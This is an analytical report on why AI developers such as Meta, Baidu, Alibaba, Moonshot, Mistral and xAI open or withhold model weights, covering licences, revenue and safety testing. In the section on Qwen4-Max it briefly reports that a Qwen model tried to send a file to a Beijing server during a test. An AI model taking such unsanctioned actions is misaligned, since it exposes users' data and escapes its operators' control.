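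Meta reduced the risk by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, adding guardrails to its products and monitoring users for persistent attempts at misuse. The deployed system refused 98% of requests in one test concerning biological weapons. Only the data filtering would be hard to undo once the weights were public, and Meta rated the model's risk as high even with the filtered data. An open release of Muse Spark would therefore have needed safeguards that Meta had not shown it had, whereas Meta could keep monitoring customers who used the API.

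Comparison with existing open models weakens this argument. Meta's report includes tests of the hardest steps, or bottlenecks, in making and using such weapons, with scores for Muse Spark and three open models that Meta did not name:

| Bottleneck tests | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
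| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Muse Spark did better than model A on chemical threats, worse on biological ones and equally well on the third set. Meta could have argued, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that a release would add little risk, but that argument carries less weight under Meta's framework. The framework covers outcomes that people could not bring about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so an outcome still counts even if other companies' open models could help people cause it.

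Whether Muse Spark met a safety exception thus depends on which version of the exception is applied. The 2025 letter was about superintelligence, and Muse Spark was nowhere near that. In its safety report, Meta judged the model's independent technical abilities too limited for long research projects. By the framework's standard, though, Meta had a good reason not to publish the weights, and that standard is the best available reading of Zuckerberg's vague 2024 exception.

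Meta's test results for Muse Spark gave it a good reason to withhold the weights, but they may not be why it did so. The July 2025 discussion and the reported December plan both came before Meta published those results. Wang and his colleagues may have expected them, since OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as high-risk in biology in July 2025, but the reports of their discussions concern performance. Meta described its safety work at length when it launched Muse Spark but did not connect that work with its decision to keep the weights. Under the framework, either Wang, the chief AI officer, or the director of alignment and risk, who supports him, decides whether to approve a model, so the final judgement belonged partly to an interested party.

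Meta's circumstances more closely fitted Zuckerberg's commercial exception, which covered a model that became "more of the product itself". Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users by July 2025, and Muse Spark became the model behind it. By 2026 the model was hard to separate from the product, and a rival with the weights could have built much the same assistant into its own app.

### Rivals, costs and new leaders

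DeepSeek's R1 hurt Meta mainly by drawing outside developers away from Llama. Some commentators thought that Meta had hurt itself by opening Llama. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is 'Now in Sight'* (Jackson, 2025) claimed that this had backfired financially when DeepSeek released cheaper and more advanced models based on Llama. The claim overstates Llama's part, because DeepSeek built R1 on its own V3 model. DeepSeek did use Llama to spread its own methods, by training versions of Llama and Qwen on R1's outputs and publishing them as smaller models.

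Habibi associates closing with a large lead, but Meta began to consider it when it had no lead at all. A firm without a lead gains little from a release, since outsiders have a better model to work on, and it may do better to rebuild in private. Muse Spark probably had a lead over the free models available when it launched, sixteen days before DeepSeek published V4, and that lead would have favoured closure for Habibi's original reason.

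The cost of the new team does not by itself explain why Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private, because doing so could recover the money only if the weights earned income that Meta would have lost by releasing them. Large costs did put Zuckerberg under pressure to find such income, as the analyst's question in July 2025 showed. That pressure grew when Meta's cash flow fell by 91% in the second quarter of 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%*). In 2024 Zuckerberg had been willing to release even a very expensive model as long as this helped Meta, but by 2026 the costs were larger and the benefit of a release was less clear.

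Weiss dates the turn away from open source to the Scale AI deal, and Wang took part in the earliest reported discussion of a closed model. His arrival may well have sped up the change, because he had no stake in Llama, but he seems an unlikely main cause. According to Axios, he wanted Meta to spread access to AI and to give developers an American open model. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes him as an outsider whom Zuckerberg hired to bring urgency to an organisation that had struggled. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of Meta's votes, so no chief AI officer could have closed its models against his wishes. The failure of Llama 4 gave Zuckerberg a reason to replace both the people in charge and their policy.

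## Release policies at Baidu, Alibaba and Moonshot

The Chinese search company Baidu moved towards open release while Meta was moving away from it. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued for much of 2024 that open models could not keep up with closed ones. In February 2025, less than four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu said it would publish the weights of its next flagship. Alibaba, a much larger company with a cloud business, released the weights of one flagship in August 2026 but withheld those of the next in November. Moonshot AI, a start-up, lets anyone download its largest model but charges big companies that resell it.

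### Baidu drops its case for closed models

At Baidu's developer conference in April 2024, chief executive Robin Li predicted that open models would fall further and further behind. He argued that a company with a strong large model can shrink it into small ones, and that small versions of Baidu's Ernie 4.0 beat open models of the same size. In a talk to staff that leaked the same month, he said only closed models offered a real way to make money, which a developer needs to pay for chips and talent. In July he called open models an "IQ tax", Chinese slang for a purchase a clever buyer would avoid, though he said they were useful in teaching and research.

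Li later argued that closed models also cost less to run, because many customers share one service and keep its chips busy, while a company that runs its own copy of an open model pays for chips that often stand idle. This is a good argument against running a model in-house but a weak one against open weights, because any cloud company can serve an open model to many customers from the same chips.

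Baidu also had income from its models to protect in 2024. It reported more than 200 million users of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, and charged 59.9 yuan (about $8) a month for the version that ran on Ernie 4.0. It also sold access to its models through its cloud. A free model of similar quality would have threatened both subscriptions and cloud sales.

By early 2025 Ernie Bot had fallen behind ByteDance's Doubao and DeepSeek's app. Baidu's revenue fell 2% in the last quarter of 2024, although its AI cloud revenue grew 26%. In mid-February Baidu announced that it would make Ernie Bot free in April and open Ernie 4.5 from 30 June. On an earnings call a few days later, Li said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models greatly helps adoption, because people try them out of curiosity.

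Baidu published ten Ernie 4.5 models on 30 June 2025, the date it had set. It used the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no user or revenue threshold. The models ranged from 0.3 billion to 424 billion parameters.

Li's reversal is easier to explain than Zuckerberg's, because Li had never presented closed models as a matter of principle. He had made a prediction, and R1 proved it wrong. Commercial interest alone would also have been reason enough to change his mind in early 2025, since Baidu had just stopped charging for its chatbot and needed developers' attention. Baidu did not apply the new policy to every later model. When it unveiled Ernie 5.0 in November 2025, it offered the model through its own products and API, without downloadable weights.

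### Alibaba's open models and closed flagships

Alibaba sells computing through its cloud, so it gains when customers have good, cheap models to run there. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told its annual cloud conference that Alibaba wanted its Qwen models to become the Android of the AI era, and that open models would create far more value than closed ones. At the same event Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, its largest language model at the time, but did not release its weights. The Android comparison fits this practice quite well, since Google gives away Android's code but keeps its app store and many of its own apps proprietary.

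Press accounts of Alibaba's policy disagree, partly because writers use "flagship" for both the largest Qwen model that anyone can download and the Max models at the top of the range.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, largest version 235 billion parameters | Open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| Early 2026 | Qwen3.5 | Open |
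| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed, with two smaller Qwen3.6 models open |
| Mid-2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Text-only version open, under a custom licence |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed, with a smaller Qwen4 model opened in December |

Alibaba had already kept Qwen2.5-Max closed, as the primer *Alibaba Qwen 2.5* records, before it released Qwen3-Max, which the newsletter AI Central called the first major Qwen model to launch without open weights. AI Central dated the turn to closed models to September 2025. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* shows the usual division, in which Alibaba kept the trillion-parameter Max model closed and opened other models in the same family, including one with 235 billion parameters that also handles images. Only one earlier Max model fits the contrast that Stan (2026) drew between the new model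 and earlier Qwen flagships in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) described the Max series before August 2026 as closed and available to customers only through the API.

Alibaba has usually opened its small and mid-sized models and sold access to its best one. It came close to stating this as a policy in spring 2026. After launching three closed models within three days, it said it would keep offering open models in "developer-friendly sizes", according to AI Central. Around the same time, it started charging for access to its programming tool Qwen Code, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* noted.

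A change of staff does not explain this pattern. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, resigned soon after the Qwen3.5 release, four colleagues reportedly followed him, and Alibaba put the project under closer supervision by senior managers. More closed models came out in the following months, but Alibaba had already kept two Max models closed under Lin, and it first released a Max model's weights after he left.

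Open releases have made Qwen widely used. Alibaba counts more than 460 open Qwen models, with over 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives made by others, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Much of that use earns Alibaba nothing. It charges customers who run its models on Alibaba Cloud, but most of the open models are generally free to run in a customer's own data centre, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). A rival cloud company could also sell access to an open Qwen model and keep all the income.

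### Kimi K3 and other companies' chips

Moonshot, founded in 2023, had no cloud business to rely on. It kept its first Kimi model closed, but according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, that model attracted so little interest that the company decided to open later generations. Moonshot thus opened its models for the same reason Baidu later did, to get people to try them.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that K3 ranked third on an index by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost a third as much to use as Fable 5. When Moonshot ran short of chips and paused new subscriptions, it gave priority to existing customers, according to The Standard's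 *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*.

Moonshot had difficulty getting more chips, and in July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia ones. But publishing K3's weights would let other companies run the model on their own hardware. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had set itself, along with a technical report and some of its training software.

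K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, so most customers need a hosting company to run it. By September more than ten outside services offered the model, including Together AI, Fireworks and DigitalOcean, according to TMTPost's *免费的代价* (2026), an analysis of how Chinese developers charge abroad. Several had bought or rented chips to run K3 themselves instead of just passing requests on to Moonshot.

Without a contract, Moonshot would have earned nothing from those sales. It would still have gained users and publicity, which mattered to a young company seeking investors, but its own revenue was growing fast enough to matter too. TMTPost reports that Moonshot's annualised revenue (monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $100 million in March 2026, $200 million in May and $300 million in mid-June, with more than 70% coming from its API. The company had also reportedly filed confidentially for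 a stock-market listing in Hong Kong, and investors would want steady income.

### What the K3 licence charges for

Moonshot's earlier licence, for the Kimi K2 model released in July 2025, added only one condition to the standard MIT text (Willison, 2026). Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2".

The new licence, published with the weights on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, keeps that rule and adds a second. The second rule applies to any company that sells outsiders access to a language model and lets them control its inputs, settings or training data. If that company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The test counts all of the group's revenue, so a cloud company that earns billions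 from storage needs an agreement before it sells any access to K3. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt, as are customers of Moonshot's own products or of hosts it has certified. A company can also build K3 into a feature of its own product without an agreement.

Moonshot's clause is much better suited to collecting a share of resale revenue than Llama's threshold was, because it applies specifically to resellers and its $20 million threshold is so low that almost every sizeable reseller exceeds it. Interconnected called the figure "comically low".

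The licence does not set a price. Passing the $20 million threshold only triggers negotiations, according to TMTPost, which says it is a common misreading that a company above it automatically owes Moonshot 30% of its sales. The 30% figure comes from a late-August report, based on three unnamed people, that Moonshot was seeking up to that share from Microsoft, Amazon and Google in early-stage talks. Moonshot's only public arrangement by then was with the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International, which announced in July that the two would share revenue from Kimi.

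Other Chinese developers have written similar terms:

| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Hosting companies with group revenue above $20 million in 12 months | Large products must display the model's name |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosting companies and sellers of AI work assistants with revenue above a reported $50 million in 12 months | |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | All hosting companies and sellers of AI work assistants | Large products must display the model's name |
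| MiniMax M3 | Commercial users whose M3 product earns more than $20 million a year | Smaller commercial users must display the name and notify MiniMax |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3-Flash | Nobody (MIT licence) | None beyond keeping the copyright notice |

Besides resale, Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next covers any "AI work assistant", which it defines as a product mainly for coding or office work, such as Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork. A start-up of any size must therefore ask Alibaba before building a competing assistant on the model. This part of the licence protects Alibaba's products in the way Goldman thought Llama's threshold protected Meta's.

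Zhipu seems to be an exception, because it attached no conditions even though it depends heavily on paid access. Its open platform and API brought in 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. TMTPost argues that a permissive licence is a cheap way for such a company to reach developers, who may later buy access from Zhipu once they are used to the model. GLM-5.3-Flash is also priced in China at a tenth of GLM-5.3, so Zhipu has less to lose when another company hosts it.

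### Why charging resellers is a middle course

K3 is as useful as any other open-weight model to researchers and to banks that keep their data on their own machines, because they can download, study, retrain and run it for free. For Amazon or Microsoft, it is closer to a closed model, because they need Moonshot's agreement and may have to pay for every sale. Moonshot gives up income mainly from users who would probably not have paid much, and tries to collect it from companies that make money from the model.

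The effect on the release rule is easy to calculate. Let *h* be the revenue that hosts earn from a model and *s* the share they pay to its developer. The developer then releases if

**a + c + v + s·h > p·r + k**

For the invented company with a large paid business, r is 2,000, a + c is 400, k is 100 and v is zero. Without a fee, it releases its model only if it would lose less than 15% of its paid revenue. If all the lost revenue went to hosts that charged the same prices and paid the company 30% of it, the limit would rise to about 21%. If the company lost 60% of its paid revenue, it would recover 360 of the 1,200 lost and would still be better off withholding the weights.

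A 30% share therefore makes little difference to a company that could have served those customers itself, but it is worth more to one without enough chips to do so. Moonshot was turning new subscribers away in July, so it could not have made many of the hosts' sales itself, and any fee on those sales was extra income.

The fee is hard to collect from large cloud companies. A small host that sells K3 by the token can easily work out what it owes, but a large cloud company often sells K3 as one item in a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, with discounts and reserved capacity, so it is unclear how much of that money K3 earned. Moonshot would also need to check how much its model had been used, while the cloud company has to keep its customers' data private. TMTPost identifies these problems as the sticking points in the talks.

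The contracts also create a new legal risk for Moonshot. When an American company downloaded a Kimi model, the two had no business relationship. The trade lawyer Peter Harrell has argued that courts might treat such a download as an exempt transfer of information, which the US government could not easily prohibit. Interconnected points out that a signed agreement looks much more like a transaction that the Commerce Department could block, and that sanctions on Moonshot would clearly cover it. Moonshot took on this risk while officials in Washington were discussing restrictions on Chinese models.

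A paid licence also makes a release weaker evidence that a company believes in openness. If hosts pay enough, even a company that placed no value on openness would publish the weights, as another way to sell the model.

### Alibaba opens a Max model

Alibaba followed Moonshot within days, previewing Qwen3.8 in July and saying it would publish the weights. On 3 August it launched the full Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). It charged customers outside China $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens.

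Lv, a journalist, attributed the change to the success of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, which had won market share with cheap open models. In Lv's interpretation, Alibaba valued influence over the software people would build with AI agents more than the profits of a closed API. In its release notes, the Qwen team cited the wide adoption of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 and said it was releasing a Max-class model openly for the first time.

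Qwen3.8-Max's competitive position supports Lv's interpretation. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked the model fifth overall and second among open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was already free to download, so keeping Qwen3.8-Max closed would have protected little revenue and left the publicity to Moonshot.

Alibaba also left some features out of the downloadable version, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The model is still very capable, but it reads only text and always reasons at length before it answers. The version on Alibaba's own service also reads images, can skip the reasoning, accepts up to a million tokens by default and comes with built-in tools. The Qwen team recommends the API to developers who want the smoothest integration.

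In early August, TechNode relayed a report that Alibaba planned to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned from Qwen3.8-Max, though the percentage was still under negotiation. This would have let Alibaba earn money from customers outside its own cloud. The model's custom licence, with its reported threshold of $50 million, gave Alibaba a way to demand such a share. Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, which requires no payment.

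### Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later the two companies made opposite choices. On 23 October Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, built by training K3 much further, and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on the hosting site Hugging Face. Huawei announced that its chips could run the model, giving Moonshot another source of outside computing power.

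Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November through its API and its own apps. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, like its predecessor. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that Alibaba had not made the model open-weight but would soon offer smaller versions. Alibaba's launch post did not mention weights for the Max model, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum. Alibaba does not appear to have explained the decision anywhere else.

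Safety is one possible reason. Alibaba added protections to Qwen4-Max amid concern about the use of open-weight models in cyberattacks, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026). Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve the model's ability to carry out attacks, kept data for defensive work, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Alibaba had also faced criticism in October, when the Canadian developer Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

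But removing dangerous training data is most useful for a model that a company means to release, since users cannot easily undo it. Moonshot used the same method to prepare K3.1 Pro for release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
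|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do, and by that standard it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher. This argument from marginal risk has the weakness that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned about. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 had three months earlier. Alibaba may have seen similar results and judged the danger too great, but it has not said so.

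Qwen4-Max also had no lead to protect. It came first on only four of the 16 tests that Alibaba published, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 came first on the others. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, Alibaba reported a score of 48.5 for Qwen4-Max and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. With a free rival this strong, the release rule would have predicted another open release.

Qwen4-Max's main advantage was its lower cost. On one of Alibaba's internal tests, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67, and Alibaba cut its prices by a quarter. The savings came partly from a new design, whereas Qwen3.8-Max had been an enlarged version of the openly available Qwen3.5. Publishing the weights would have revealed the new design to competitors and allowed other hosts to match Alibaba's costs.

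On 4 December Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B, a much smaller model with the new architecture, so secrecy about the design cannot have been the whole reason for withholding the full-sized model. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the smaller model carries the Apache 2.0 licence and that the Qwen team plans more open models in the series. Since anyone could then study the architecture, Alibaba was mainly protecting its sales of access to the full-sized model.

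Alibaba was better placed than Moonshot to make those sales itself. It has its own data centres and chip business, and Wu has set a target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. It does not need outside hosts to keep up with demand, and customers can use Qwen4-Max only through an Alibaba service. This probably explains much of the difference between the two companies in November, but not why Alibaba changed course after August, since it owned the same cloud then. Given the history of the Max series, Qwen3.8-Max looks like an exception that Alibaba made when Kimi K3 was drawing worldwide attention, and Qwen4-Max looks like a return to its usual practice.

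### What the Chinese government encouraged

Chinese officials have praised open models more strongly as the models have succeeded. Krywko reports that President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A conference statement described open source as a vital way to make AI available to more people. Xinhua contrasted Chinese openness with a closed Western approach that it said let a few companies and countries monopolise the technology. It noted that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that Singapore and Malaysia had chosen Qwen and DeepSeek for national projects.

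Such projects let the government extend Chinese influence without China having to supply all the chips. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Zhang that open source was embedding Chinese technical standards in the work of developers abroad. He also thought that efficient open models were in the companies' own interest, because American chip restrictions kept them from competing by building ever larger closed services.

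The encouragement has left companies considerable freedom. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 already supported open-source software, yet Baidu kept its models closed for most of that period. Li made his "IQ tax" remark at the 2024 edition of the same Shanghai conference. Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max four months after Xi's call for openness. The commerce ministry's October proposal gave it no obvious reason to close the model, since open-source technology would receive automatic approval.

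## Mistral's and xAI's promises of openness

European governments also wanted a domestic AI industry, and they had a start-up, Mistral AI, that argued for open models. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in April 2023. On 26 February 2024 it launched its best model without releasing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Three days later Elon Musk sued OpenAI, partly for closing its models. His company, xAI, has since released the weights of two old versions of its Grok chatbot and missed the date he gave for a third.

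### Mistral's founding case

Mistral used the history of software to argue for open models, as Zuckerberg would ten months later. In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), Mistral AI wrote that proprietary products had also come first in operating systems and web browsers, and predicted that open AI models would soon outperform closed ones for most uses. The same day, it released its first model, Mistral 7B, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has "no restrictions on use or ...", according to The Next Web's *Paris-based Mistral releases first generative AI model* (2023).

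Mistral said it would develop proprietary models alongside its open ones and let paying customers run them on their own machines. It needed this kind of income. Mistral had raised €105 million in June 2023 but expected that it might have to find other kinds of funding, according to *'The economics of trading equity for compute are not great'* (Smith, 2023). A free model was a cheap way for an unknown company with almost no sales to attract developers and investors.

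In December 2023 Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, again under Apache 2.0. The company reported that Mixtral matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard tests and called it the strongest open-weight model with a permissive licence. Investors valued Mistral at about $2 billion that month. At the same time, Mistral opened an API whose best model, Mistral Medium, had no public weights. Mistral was therefore already keeping its strongest model closed before the Microsoft deal.

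### The AI Act and the Microsoft deal

While Mistral was preparing these releases, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, had warned that the act could kill the company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly argued that the law should regulate AI products but not the underlying models, just as it does not regulate programming languages. He thought heavy duties on models would favour large companies that could afford to comply.

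Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. They kept some binding duties for general-purpose models but gave open-source ones a partial exemption.

Mistral launched Mistral Large in February, before Parliament had held its final vote. Microsoft would sell access to the model through its Azure cloud and invest €15 million in the company. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament who had worked on the act, complained that talk of protecting European champions seemed to have been a front for lobbying by American technology companies. The European Commission said it would look at the deal.

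Microsoft's investment came to less than 1% of Mistral's valuation, too little to give it much control. Britain's competition authority decided in May 2024 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. Mensch's argument about regulating products had also never depended on Mistral's models being open. He responded to the criticism by saying that Mistral was still independent and committed to open-weight models, and he asked for patience because the company had few chips.

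The lawmakers had a stronger case about timing. Mistral began selling Mistral Medium three days after the negotiators' deal, so it must have been preparing to sell closed models while politicians were defending it as Europe's open alternative. Its founding statement had allowed for proprietary models, but politicians who knew the company through its free downloads could easily have missed that.

### Mistral opens its flagship again

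Mistral kept releasing some weights after February 2024. It published the weights of Mistral Large 2 that July for research only, and businesses needed a paid licence. It released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025 without public weights. The company raised €600 million in June 2024 and €1.7 billion in September 2025, with most of the second sum coming from ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. The second round valued Mistral at more than $14 billion, according to the encyclopedia article *Mistral AI*.

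Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 on 2 December 2025. *Introducing Mistral 3* (Mistral AI, 2025) describes it as a 675-billion-parameter model and the company's "most capable model to date". Writing for the European Open Source AI Index, Liesenfeld (2025) welcomed a strong European model that would help organisations keep control of their data, but accused Mistral of "open-washing" for calling the model open source while keeping the training data secret.

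By then, Mistral had less to gain from keeping its best model closed. Few free models came close to Mistral Large in early 2024, but by late 2025 free Chinese models had reduced the income Mistral could protect by keeping its model closed (*p·r* in the release rule). Mistral had also raised enough money from investors to do without some of that income.

European demand for models that run locally also helped, though less directly. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, describes self-hosting as central to Mistral's approach, because businesses can run its models on a modest cluster of their own computers. Mistral now markets its products as "sovereign AI" to public bodies, banks and manufacturers. But a bank that wants to keep its data in-house needs only a private copy of the weights, which Mistral could sell under contract without publishing them. A public release also lets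 the bank test the model before paying and keep using it if Mistral stops supporting it. Mistral stopped recommending Large 3 for new projects on 31 October 2026, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025), but anyone with a copy can keep running it.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral introduced Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 6 October 2026. At first, customers could use it only through an API. Le Recul, a French site that checks AI companies' claims, counted six uses of "open-weight" in the announcement (*Mistral Large 4*, 2026), while Mistral's documentation listed the weights and licence as "Coming soon".

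Mistral had promised both by the end of October and published them on the 29th. Between the promise and the release, it trained the model for three more weeks, which improved its coding and cyber defence scores, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The new licence is narrower than Apache 2.0. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, describes it as an adapted MIT licence that lets people use the model freely unless they sell hosting of it, and considers it more generous than many people had feared. Mistral has followed Moonshot in treating hosts differently from other users, and for a similar reason. It runs a cloud business and trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Without the condition, another host could use Mistral's own model to take its cloud customers. Mistral may also lose the AI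 Act's exemption for open-source models because of the condition.

Mistral had no clear lead to protect. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* described the model as the best open-weight model for coding, but Cornelißen placed it behind the best Chinese open models overall. A European buyer who doesn't want a Chinese model may still prefer it, and open weights make Mistral's offer of independence more convincing. Mistral's releases since December 2025 are therefore good for its business, which makes them little evidence of how much its founders would sacrifice for openness.

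### Musk's lawsuit and Grok-1

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, accused it of breaking a commitment to open-source its language models. He called this and other understandings a "founding agreement", while OpenAI said no formal agreement existed, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He asked the court to make OpenAI, whose best model at the time was GPT-4, open its research and technology to the public.

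xAI's own chatbot was closed when Musk filed the suit on 29 February 2024. On 11 March he said that xAI would open-source Grok that week, and six days later it published Grok-1 under Apache 2.0. Capital Brief's *Musk to open-source xAI’s Grok chatbot* interpreted the announcement as another move in his feud with Sam Altman. xAI had reportedly been in talks to raise up to $6 billion, so it could use the attention.

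Anyone could use, change or sell the released model, which had 314 billion parameters and was much larger than Mixtral. But xAI published a raw version from October 2023, before it had trained Grok to hold conversations. Eleven days later, it announced a better model, Grok-1.5, and did not release its weights. xAI had little to lose, because people mainly paid for Grok as part of a subscription to Musk's social network X, and the free download did not include the chatbot's connection to X.

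### The promises about Grok 2 and Grok 3

Musk turned this into a general rule when xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025. He said xAI would open each version once the next was fully out, and he expected to open Grok 2 when Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. xAI launched Grok 4 that July with Grok 2 still closed. In early August, around the time OpenAI released gpt-oss, Musk said xAI would open Grok 2 the following week.

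xAI published the weights on 23 August. Musk called the model Grok 2.5 and said it had been the company's best model the year before. He added, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*, "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months."

| When | What the company or Musk promised | What happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Grok-1 that week | Released on 17 March, within the week |
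| February 2025 | Grok 2 once Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months | Released six months later, after Grok 4 |
| Early August 2025 | Grok 2 the following week | Released on 23 August, about a week late |
| 23 August 2025 | Grok 3 in about six months | No release found, over nine months after the due date |
| April 2026 | xAI's advanced Grok models, no date given | No release found |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 by the end of the month | Released on 29 October, on time |

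Musk still publicly stood by the promise about Grok 3 in February 2026, as the six months were running out. When someone asked him on X whether xAI would open the model, he replied "Yes", according to TechBriefly (2026). He gave no new date.

xAI's circumstances had changed since August. It had spent $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025, according to the newsletter Natural 20, and on 2 February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it ahead of a planned stock-market listing. Now called SpaceXAI, the business launched Grok 4.5 in July, its first model since going public, as Axios reported. By August its flagship was Grok 4.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). These events may have made managers more cautious about giving away technology, or simply kept them busy. They did nothing to delay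 the condition in Musk's own rule, since Grok 3 already had several successors.

In July 2026, users found that xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, could upload whole directories of their private files to the company's servers. xAI disabled the feature and published the tool's code under the Apache 2.0 license. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, saw the release as a response to the backlash. People can use the code to check what the tool does on their computers, but the release does not include the Grok models.

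### What the Grok 2 licence allows

xAI attached far more conditions to Grok 2 than to Grok-1. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* described the licence in August 2025 as non-commercial. The version dated 4 November 2025, in which xAI (2025) set out the terms, permits commercial use by companies that follow its acceptable-use policy. Anyone who distributes the model or a product containing it must display "Powered by xAI".

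Users may fine-tune Grok 2 but may not use the model or its outputs to train any other general-purpose AI model. That rules out distillation, which DeepSeek expressly allows. The text is confusing on this point, because a later clause says that the agreement places no restrictions on the use of outputs.

The Grok 2 licence is also revocable. xAI cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, but it can try to withdraw their legal right to use them. A hobbyist might ignore this, but a business that has built a product on the model can't, so it gets much less of the independence from a supplier that draws some companies to open weights.

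### How the lawsuit ended

OpenAI's lawyers used xAI's record against Musk at the trial in spring 2026. On 30 April, William Savitt asked Musk whether xAI had open-sourced its own advanced versions of Grok. "No, but it will," Musk replied, according to The Verge's *An “ongoing conversation” around open source*. Savitt also cited the 2016 email in which Musk had agreed that OpenAI should become less open. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Savitt had told the jury at the start of the trial that there was no record of a promise to Musk to "open-source everything".

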